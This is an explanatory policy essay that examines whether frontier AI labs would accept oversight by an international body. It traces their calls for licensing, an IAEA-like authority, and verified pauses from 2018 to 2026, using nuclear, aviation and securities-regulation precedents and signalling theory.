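# Would AI Labs Join an International Governance Body? The Evidence from Their Calls for Coordination

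## What it would mean for a company to join an international body

Several frontier labs, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability, have asked for an international body to oversee such models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. An international body is an organisation that several states set up, by treaty or looser agreement, to set, check or enforce rules across borders. No worldwide body with power over frontier AI exists yet, so any judgement about whether the labs would take part has to rely on what they have said and done so far.

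Treaty organisations normally have states as members, not companies. Under the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, for example, the members are states, so a power company that runs a reactor cannot join. The agency, which inspects nuclear plants, must also respect those states' sovereign rights in its work. Similarly, OpenAI could not sign a treaty on AI, but it could urge the United States to sign or reject one, and it could comply well or badly with the rules that followed. Both matter because international cooperation on AI needs the American government and the American companies together, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues.

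### A ladder of participation

Taking part could require a company to give up almost nothing or nearly everything. The forms it might take are listed below, roughly from least to most demanding.

1. Advising. The lab sends experts to the body's committees and comments on draft rules. It gives up some staff time and gains some influence over the rules.
2. Sharing information. The lab reports what its models can do, what has gone wrong and who has tried to steal from it. OpenAI did a version of this when it disclosed its safety incidents of 2026 to the European Union's AI Office, a case that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses. The price is embarrassment, legal exposure and some loss of secrecy.
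3. Allowing outside testing before release. The lab hands a finished model to testers it does not control and waits for their results. The price is delay, and it rises steeply if the testers can refuse approval.
4. Accepting inspection and audit. Outsiders examine the lab's records, data centres and training runs, sometimes at moments the lab did not choose. This is verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and it puts trade secrets within reach of strangers.
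5. Obeying an order to slow or stop. The body, or a national regulator acting on its decision, tells the lab to halt a training run or hold back a model, and the lab complies. Labs and researchers use the word pacing for slowing or pausing frontier development by agreement. The price is lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead.
6. Merging its work into a joint project. The lab puts its chips, its researchers and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into an undertaking that states run. It gives up its independence at the frontier.

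The order is only approximate. A strict duty to report every accident could hurt a lab more than a lenient annual audit. It also matters whether a lab accepts these commitments by choice or because a law requires it. A company that admits testers voluntarily can remove them when their findings become inconvenient. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects a similar problem even with information sharing. It judges that voluntary sharing between the labs and the US government already faces hurdles and will probably prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive.

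Moving from inspection to stop orders is probably the largest step, because a company under inspection still decides what to build. A lab's enthusiasm for less demanding forms of membership is therefore weak evidence that it would accept more demanding ones. A lab might even like advising a body because it could argue from inside against giving that body the power to issue orders.

### How a nuclear operator comes to be bound

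The IAEA shows how an international body can reach a private company that never joined it. The agency checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024.

The process begins when a state signs an agreement with the IAEA. Under the agency's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the state agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory or under its control. It must keep national accounts of that material, which the agency checks with independent measurements, and it must make sure that inspectors can do their work. The state then turns these duties into domestic law. A 2018 IAEA guide, which includes a model regulation, advises governments to pass legislation, name an authority responsible for the duties and license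 the operators.

A company becomes involved only after its government has made an agreement with the IAEA. The United States signed its agreement in 1977, and it took effect in 1980. *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), gives the main role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The commission informs an operator in writing that its plant is subject to IAEA safeguards, then amends the plant's licence to match. The operator may comment on the detailed arrangements for its site, but if it rejects the amendment, the commission can impose it by order.

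No one asks an operator whether it wants to take part in an IAEA inspection. When an inspection is due, the IAEA notifies the State Department, and the commission passes the notice to the operator. The operator confirms the inspectors' credentials with the commission and lets them in. A commission employee accompanies the inspectors throughout, and they may read the accounts, check the instruments, take duplicate samples and set up their own surveillance equipment. The commission can take an operator that breaks the rules to court, and wilfully breaking many of them is a crime.

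The company gets some protection for its secrets. It can ask to keep sensitive documents where inspectors can read them but not take them away, and the commission must consider the company's competitive position when deciding on the request. The company can also propose special boundaries around a commercially sensitive step in its process. These are useful precedents for AI, but protecting secrets may be harder there because a frontier lab's most valuable asset is a file that a thief could copy.

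Many states have accepted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets the IAEA look for activities they have not declared. Under the protocol, the IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice, but it can give as little as two hours for some places on a site that inspectors are already visiting.

The system has gaps that matter for AI. The American rules exclude any facility that the government judges to be of direct national security significance. The United States also had no treaty duty to accept safeguards, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only of states without nuclear weapons. It offered to accept them because Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community had objected to this unequal treatment in 1967, according to a treaty note by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. An AI treaty with a similar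 exclusion might leave out the most important models if the labs' home governments had put them to military use.

A state can also bar inspectors from a site, even if the operator would admit them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and a month later Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. A year later, Iran was still blocking inspections everywhere except the Bushehr power plant. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA could reach no conclusion for 2025 about the previously declared material it had been unable to check, which included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

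The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, but it does not license reactors or order companies to shut them down. If it cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, its board can demand action from the state and report the matter, as a last resort to the UN Security Council. So a lab that asks for "an IAEA for AI" has not yet asked for a body that could make it stop. That would require another clause in the treaty or a national regulator willing to act.

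### The two American models

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the heads of the three labs cite different precedents: Sam Altman of OpenAI cites the IAEA, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cites the Federal Aviation Administration, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government regulator that can withhold approval. Nobody may lawfully operate a civil aircraft in the United States without an airworthiness certificate, a requirement that the National Academies trace to a 1926 statute. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases that a manufacturer goes through to get a new model into service. The agency sets the rules that the design must meet, the manufacturer proposes how it will show compliance, and the two agree on a plan. Ground and flight tests follow. If the aircraft passes,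 the agency issues one certificate for the design and another for its manufacture. The FAA estimates that the process takes five to nine years for a wholly new type. The agency delegates some of the checking to the manufacturers' own staff, under its supervision, but insists that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft. It spent about five years on the Boeing 737 MAX and approved it in 2017, but two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2022 the agency tightened its rules to protect manufacturers' employees who do the delegated checking from pressure by their employers. A regulator of frontier AI would also be tempted to delegate, since so much of the expertise is inside the labs.

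The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that supervises American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory body, meaning an organisation that an industry pays for and that sets and enforces rules for its members. Members' fees provide most of its money, and its board includes governors from inside and outside the industry, as FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) explains. It examines firms, vets new applicants and brings disciplinary cases, and is itself supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anyone who wants to run a brokerage must join, and FINRA can fine members or bar people from the trade, as InvestmentNews' *Finra* (2017) points out. Hester Peirce, a securities lawyer who later became an SEC commissioner, thinks the label "self-regulatory" is misleading for this reason. In *The Financial Industry Regulatory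 Authority*, she describes a private organisation with a great deal of government-backed control over its members and too little accountability for how it uses that control. Without the backing of federal law, a FINRA for AI would be closer to a club, because its members could resign.

Both models are national. The FAA works with its foreign counterparts on approving imports, but its authority, like FINRA's, is American. A lab that wants either model is first asking its own government to bind it, and extending the rules to other countries would take a further agreement. Another concern is that the lab might benefit from those rules. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators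 come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A lab could therefore call for regulation because it wants restraint, because it wants protection from competitors, or only because it wants to sound responsible. Signalling theory, which political scientists developed largely to explain how hostile states read each other, offers a way to tell these motives apart. Cheap talk is a statement that has no consequences for the speaker, whether or not the speaker means it. A costly signal is a statement or act that would hurt a speaker who did not mean it. Kai Quek explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) that a plain statement cannot credibly reveal a private intention when listeners know that the speaker has a reason to misrepresent it.

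An example with invented numbers shows how a costly signal can solve this problem. Suppose a reputation for responsibility is worth 10 to any lab. A speech in favour of a global regulator costs 0, so sincere and insincere labs both give one, and the audience cannot tell them apart. Now suppose a lab can sign a contract that gives outside auditors a veto over its releases. If signing costs 6 to a lab that meant to heed auditors anyway and 40 to a lab that meant to ignore them, only the sincere lab signs. A signal separates the two whenever it costs the sincere lab less than the benefit of being believed and the insincere lab more.

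In the same example, if the contract cost the sincere lab 12, neither lab would sign, and a refusal would prove nothing about motives. This problem is common when people try to reassure others, because the steps that would do so, such as letting outsiders inspect or giving up a capability, are burdensome even for the honest.

Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They distinguish four mechanisms by when and how the sender pays:

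- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is painful to break, such as a pledge to test every model.
- Sunk costs fall at the outset, as when a developer builds testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall later and keep falling. A lab that accepted continuing verification, or a running account of the chips in its data centres, would pay in this way.
- Reducible costs also fall at the outset, but the sender can earn them back over time by its later conduct. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine.

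Much of what the labs have offered is hand-tying, but a public pledge deters a company from breaking it only if somebody would notice and penalize the company. A voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges the company to keep, may therefore constrain a company tightly in a year of close press attention and hardly at all in the next. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may weigh the consequences of breaking a promise differently from governments, so an official could misjudge how much a promise means to the company that made it.

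The CSET researchers also looked at how two labs had released language models. They counted it in Anthropic's favour that it had held back its Claude chatbot until a rival put out a comparable product, which meant forgoing an early start. They thought less of the signal that OpenAI sent with its "system card" for GPT-4, a long public account of the model's risks, because the company's rush to release ChatGPT a few months earlier had drowned it out. (One of the researchers, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.)

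A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if others act too, usually in a way that can be checked. Such promises deserve particular suspicion because they require nothing of a lab until the condition is met, so a lab that privately expects it never to be met can make even the most sweeping promises without risk. A conditional commitment may still be entirely reasonable, since a lab that stops alone may hand its lead to a rival.

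### What to ask of a lab's statement

When a lab calls for an international body, it matters who would run it. The body could be run by an assembly of states, an American agency with foreign partners, or a board on which the labs hold seats. A company would give up less control if it helped choose the people in charge.

Another question is how much power the body would have, which the ladder helps to answer. Words such as "oversight", "coordination" and "standards" can describe almost every form of participation, from sending an expert to a committee to halting a training run. If the statement does not make clear whether the body could block a release or stop a training run, the safest reading is that the lab has not agreed to either.

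The conditions under which a lab would obey an international body matter as much as the body's powers. Some labs may accept orders only if every American competitor is under the same orders, others only if Chinese developers are too. It also matters who decides whether the condition has been met, because a lab that decides this for itself could avoid an order by saying it hasn't.

The last question is what the lab gives up now, before any treaty exists. It could delay a release at a loss, sign a contract that lets auditors publish what they find, or support a domestic law that would bind it next year whatever its rivals did. Speeches alone don't show whether a lab is sincere, because an insincere lab could give the same ones.

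## What the labs asked for from 2018 to 2025

### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI made its earliest promise of this kind in 2018, when it was still a non-profit, and the promise did not involve an international body. It appeared in OpenAI's Charter, which set out how the organisation would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

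Taken literally, this promise would require OpenAI to abandon its own attempt at AGI and put its people to work for a rival, which is close to the top of the ladder of participation. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and had better than even odds of success. The promise also applied only if OpenAI was behind. If two labs were equally close to AGI, each could say that the other wasn't about to get there first. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, and the better it did at that, the less likely it was to have to step aside.

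The promise required no sacrifice from OpenAI in 2018, but in early 2023 the company cited it in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, along with a cap on investors' returns, as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives. Asking for trust on the basis of the promise gave OpenAI more to lose by breaking it, so the promise constrained the company a little.

It is doubtful that OpenAI would still honour the Charter clause about helping a rival to finish first. The clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In April 2026, however, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out a new list of the company's principles and left the clause out. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That would allow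 a pause, but it commits OpenAI to nothing in particular. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, since leaving a promise out of a new document does not withdraw it. But Altman also promised in the new principles to be open about when, how and why they changed, and he did not explain this omission.

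### Altman before the Senate

Altman's first prominent request for regulation was mostly about American law. He testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would test such models before release, with both internal and outside testers, and publish the results. A range of experts and organisations would write and update the standards.

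The word "or" in that request matters because a company that registers a model tells the government what it is building, whereas a company that needs a licence has to wait for permission and may not get it. According to Quartz, Altman went further when he spoke to the senators and called for a new agency to license large models. He also told them that independent audits were very important, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The law firm Pillsbury's summary of the hearing lists four senators who supported a federal AI agency, including the Republican Lindsey Graham.

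The international part of the written testimony was much vaguer. Altman said it was important for policymakers to consider how to apply licensing around the world, including by "examining potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms", but he did not say who would run such a mechanism or what it could do to a company. To his credit, he did not make American licensing depend on foreign licensing, so he was asking for a national rule that could bind OpenAI before any treaty existed.

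Altman could also point out that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and had let the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, test whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. OpenAI gave something up by waiting. But Altman did not suggest that the testers could have blocked the release, so OpenAI had accepted only the mildest form of outside testing.

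Altman was already using some of the language that later became prominent. He told the senators that OpenAI would work with them to maintain American leadership in key areas of AI, and he hoped for measures that would keep the country "in the lead on AI".

### "Something like an IAEA"

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a more ambitious proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

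The founders proposed that the leading developers coordinate, and described two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join. Or the developers could agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier grew each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement. The founders also expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed them, and regulate how developers secured them. It would concentrate on risks to human survival and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

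OpenAI's founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. They placed the systems of 2023 below it and compared their risks with those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict control of systems that nobody had yet built.

### Placing the proposal on the ladder

The proposal covers almost every step above advising, but OpenAI did not commit equally to all of them. The founders suggested tracking computing power and energy use. This would count as sharing information if the labs reported their own figures, and as inspection if outsiders checked them. The tests of compliance would count as outside testing, and inspections and audits belong one step higher. The founders were firmest about these powers, writing that efforts above the threshold "will need to be subject to" the authority,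 although they thought such an authority would only "likely" become necessary, and "eventually".

The power to restrict deployment takes the proposal part of the way to the next step, in which labs obey orders to slow or stop. An authority with that power could keep a finished model off the market, which the real IAEA cannot do to a reactor. But the founders did not list a power to halt a training run. A yearly limit on capability would slow development itself, and the joint government project could take a lab to the top of the ladder, but the founders offered both only as examples of what governments and companies "could" do. OpenAI therefore seems to have endorsed inspection and some control over releases, and to have been willing to discuss the rest.

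The founders did not settle whether the yearly limit would apply to each lab separately or only to the best system in the world, and this affects how much it would have held OpenAI back. Suppose capability had an agreed unit, the leading lab stood at 100 and its nearest rival at 50, and the limit allowed capability to double each year. If the limit applied to each lab, the leader would reach 200 after a year and the rival 100, and the leader would keep its advantage for as long as the agreement lasted. If it applied only to the best system, the rival could also reach 200. The founders wrote of capability "at the frontier", which suggests the second version. That version would be worse for the leader, so a company with a lead would have every reason to argue for the first once negotiations began.

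The proposal also did not say who would make the decisions. The founders did not specify which states would have to join the authority, whether China would be one of them, or whether companies would have seats. They wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and thought people around the world should decide the limits democratically, but admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Someone would also have to measure capability and rule that a lab had crossed the threshold. If the labs did this themselves, they could choose when the authority's powers began.

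The timing was just as uncertain, because the founders said only "eventually". They also gave no number for the threshold. Quartz observed at the time that it was unclear which models would fall below it, or how the exemption fitted with the licensing Altman had proposed to Congress the week before.

OpenAI's founders suggested that, until the agency existed, companies could voluntarily begin to apply parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then follow. OpenAI did not promise to adopt any specific part by a set date, or to slow down if the agency was never created. It did join the voluntary commitments that the White House announced that July. The founders thought that building superintelligence would bring enormous benefits and that trying to prevent it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They wrote that stopping it would require something like a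 global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail.

That argument is a problem for the founders' own proposal, which would need much of the same surveillance to catch developers who exceed its limit on the rate of growth. They could reply that watching a few projects with huge data centres is easier than preventing everyone from ever building such a system, and they hoped that tracking computing power and energy would make their authority workable. But monitoring that can enforce a limit on growth can probably enforce a temporary halt too, at least while frontier training needs so much hardware. So the difficulty of stopping development permanently was a poor reason for OpenAI to say nothing about what it would do if governments asked for a pause.

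The IAEA also had weaknesses as a model. Quartz pointed out that North Korea had joined the agency in 1974 and left in 1994, and that in 2019 the agency's director general had said it was struggling to keep up with inspections, partly because of budget cuts.

### Four institutions from researchers inside and outside the labs

Two months later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) described four possible bodies, with the institutional details that OpenAI's founders had skipped. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mostly from universities and included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The paper shows what policy researchers at the labs were thinking about, but it did not commit their employers to anything.

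The least demanding of the four is a Commission on Frontier AI. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess the evidence and governments review the conclusions. The commission would try to establish where experts agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Ho and colleagues doubted that this would be easy, because climate scientists had a large body of research to draw on (the panel's latest assessment cited 14,000 papers), whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was thin and governments might politicise it. A lab could take part by lending its experts.

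An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. This comes closest to the authority that OpenAI had proposed. Ho and colleagues described several degrees of checking. Countries might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation might instead check whether each country had adopted and was enforcing suitable rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. In the most intrusive version, it would detect and inspect large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. It would be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks. They had struggled to negotiate verification for the chemical weapons treaty and had failed to do so for the biological weapons treaty.

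To persuade states to join, Ho and colleagues suggested giving members access to AI technology or computing power unavailable to outsiders. Members might also refuse to import AI from countries the organisation had not certified, much as states keep out flights from countries that fail to meet aviation standards. An import ban would put pressure on the labs too, because a company whose government stayed out would lose foreign customers.

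The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies to develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that would otherwise go without it. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, is one of the precedents. For the labs, the Collaborative might be little more than a large customer. In a more speculative version, it would hold its own powerful systems and offer them to countries that accepted strict rules, but it might spread dangerous technology along with useful technology.

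The last proposal, an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would bring leading researchers together to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would need plenty of computing power and, above all, access to the labs' models. Ho and colleagues noted that access might be hard to get, because researchers with enough of it could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Researchers can do some of the work by sending a model questions and reading its answers, but they need the weights to study its inner workings. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

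This document is more cautious than OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues presented even the monitoring of compliance only as a possibility, and did not propose giving any of the four bodies the power to halt a training run. They also cited estimates that weaken the case for the threshold in OpenAI's plan, because they suggest that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $10 million in 2025. A threshold of $50 million would cover the 2023 model but miss an equally capable one two years later. An authority would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would leave it with more developers to watch.

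### How the three labs compared in 2023

OpenAI was unusual in asking for an international regulator. In *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues searched the public statements of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023 and recorded which policies each supported. They spent only nine person-hours on the search, and a blank in their table means they found nothing, which is not evidence of opposition. The rows below are the most relevant to an international body.

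| Proposal | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments coordinate on standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent evaluation before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, eventually mandatory |
| Independent review before training | Yes | Internal reviews | Registration of large models |
| Licensing or registration of developers | Yes | Nothing found | Yes, registration before large training runs |
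| Global regulator on the model of the IAEA | Yes | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Limit on computing power for new models | Yes | Nothing found | Nothing found |

All three labs supported 15 of the 27 proposals in the full survey, but these were mostly the easier ones. Several were things the labs already did, such as publishing documentation about a model or paying outsiders who find security flaws. Agreement was also looser than it appears from the totals, because Wei and colleagues counted a lab if it supported something similar to the proposal. For example, they counted Google DeepMind as supporting independent review before training, although their entry for the company mentions only internal reviews.

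The survey's findings are consistent with the suspicion that labs agree more readily to steps low on the ladder. They don't establish that Anthropic and Google DeepMind rejected the higher steps, since nine hours of searching could easily have missed a speech or an interview. Anthropic proposed that developers register large training runs with the government in advance, which could have begun without a treaty. It also wanted clarity about US antitrust law, which might prevent the labs from coordinating on safety.

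### The turn towards national leadership

In 2025 the labs spoke much more about the United States and China. In February, governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that began in Britain in 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity. He thought the governments had paid too little attention to the security risks of AI and should put them at the centre of the next summit. But he also wanted the next summit to deal with how democracies could stay ahead of authoritarian countries, and with control over the supply of chips.

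The companies put even more emphasis on winning in March 2025, when the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI described a contest between democratic AI led by the United States and authoritarian AI built by China, and asked the federal government to override the states' AI laws. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports and more government capacity to test models for national security risks. Google wanted the United States to promote policies abroad that favoured innovation. None of the three made an international body with power over the labs one of its main requests.

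Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and told senators that to keep winning, the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Two years earlier he had proposed an agency that would slow companies down, because it could refuse them permission to build or release a model.

By 2025 the labs were addressing a different government. The Trump administration had dropped its predecessor's main order on AI and wanted to hear how America could win, so the companies had little to gain by asking it for a global regulator. Their 2025 submissions are therefore weak evidence that they had changed their minds. By the same reasoning, Altman's 2023 testimony is weak evidence of what he wanted then, because he gave it to senators who were already keen to regulate. Altman later acknowledged some friction between the administration's aim and OpenAI's, saying in an interview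 that Trump's job was to make sure that America won, while OpenAI's mission was "for all of humanity" (quoted in Agarwal, 2026, *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*).

OpenAI continued to call for international coordination, but in less specific terms. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published in November, suggested that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race. The company wanted AI at around the current level to face minimal new regulation and no "50-state patchwork" of laws. It expected ordinary regulation to be of little use if superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed. In that case, it thought developers would probably have to work closely with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries, such as government institutes that test AI for safety. It also raised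 the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" as the field approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human work.

OpenAI no longer called for the inspections, compulsory audits and threshold in the 2023 proposal. It still wanted developers to be accountable to public institutions, but it no longer described an institution that could overrule them. It treated a slowdown as something for the world to decide based on further research, but did not say who would make the decision or whether OpenAI would comply.

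## What the labs asked for in 2026

At a summit on AI in Delhi in February 2026, Altman repeated his comparison from 2023. He said the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI across borders, and that it should be able to respond quickly when circumstances changed, according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026). This was no more definite than what OpenAI's founders had written in 2023. From June, however, the labs asked for a way to slow AI development itself, which OpenAI had offered in 2023 only as one possibility. They had a new reason to want this, because AI had begun to do a large share of the work of building AI.

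### Anthropic's offer to pause if others did

On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, and Jack Clark, one of its co-founders. They reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although they warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

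An AI system that could decide what to work on, as well as write code, might design its own successor without people, so Anthropic also tested this kind of judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments when a colleague had taken a wrong approach, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude was worse at improving on good ideas than at catching mistakes. On 127 other occasions, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

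Favaro and Clark thought that recursive self-improvement might never happen, but that it could come before most institutions were ready. If it did, progress would depend on the supply of computing power rather than on human researchers, who would mainly check the machines' work. Small faults in one model could grow as it built the next, until people lost control. A way to slow or stop development would be hard to design once this was underway, which is a good reason to want one beforehand even if the danger is uncertain.

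They therefore wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development, or stop it temporarily, if safety research and society needed time to catch up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, but the company had asked only for the ability to pause.

Anthropic said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for checking that developers around the world had really slowed or stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. "Expect" makes this a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour more than a pledge. It is unclear how many other developers would have to stop. If the condition means all of Anthropic's rivals at the frontier, a single company could prevent the pause by refusing, but if it means most of them, Anthropic could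 have to stop while a competitor carried on. Favaro and Clark wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple" labs in multiple countries, which fits either reading.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that the equipment has many other uses, and that a lab that cheated could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that rivals can verify each other's compliance. But such arrangements had taken decades, and they thought AI would not allow that much time. The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control.

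For the time being, Anthropic offered to have its institute research verification with others, hold discussions with policymakers and rival labs, and publish the results. Anthropic rejected pausing alone, which it could have done immediately, because that would mostly change which company was in front. Its offer therefore did little to weaken its own position at the frontier. Favaro and Clark named no organisation that would run a pause. Nolan noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the week before, which made some observers suspect a bid for attention.

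### OpenAI's organisation that could slow development

Four days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals, they wrote, should be to make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society could keep up.

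This reaches the step on the ladder at which labs obey an order to slow or stop. In 2023 the founders proposed an authority that could inspect, audit and restrict releases, and they treated a limit on the growth of capability as a separate idea. In 2026 slowing down was one of the organisation's purposes, but the proposal no longer included inspections or audits. Altman and Pachocki also wrote of making it possible for "the world" to act, which could describe a body that gives orders or one that only hosts debates between governments.

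Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not make its support depend on what rivals did, but it also did not say that it would obey the organisation. Anthropic's promise to slow down did not come with a proposal for an institution.

The same document listed building an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. The company believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its staff. OpenAI was thus asking for a way to slow a process that it was working to speed up. Altman and Pachocki's explanation was that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is difficult research, and that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on it.

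That position is coherent only if automation helps safety research more than it helps everything else. Suppose making a certain model safe takes four years of research and building it takes two. An automated researcher that doubled the speed of both would cut the safety research to two years and the building to one, so the model would still be ready before the research that makes it safe. To close the gap, the lab would have to direct the automated work heavily towards safety or delay the model. Otherwise the automated researcher would increase the need for an organisation that can slow development.

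### Amodei's coalition and the lunch at Évian

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a domestic law with more force than his company's offer to pause. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, he proposed that outside testers examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The US government could block or reverse the release of any model that presented an unacceptable risk. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay, and Amodei promised substantial money to support it.

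An American law of this kind would bind Anthropic whether or not Chinese companies accepted anything similar. But the power to block would apply to deployment, whereas recursive self-improvement would happen inside a lab, before any release. Amodei accepted that governments might need more aggressive measures if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he did not want to design those measures yet.

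Amodei proposed an international coalition of democracies. Members would coordinate their safety rules and share chips and chipmaking equipment, while denying them to adversaries. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei hoped the benefits of membership would draw in other countries until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

He took this idea to the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains in France, where about a dozen technology executives had lunch with President Trump and other leaders on 17 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays CNBC's account, which was based on unnamed sources. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. Mark Carney, the Canadian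 prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead.

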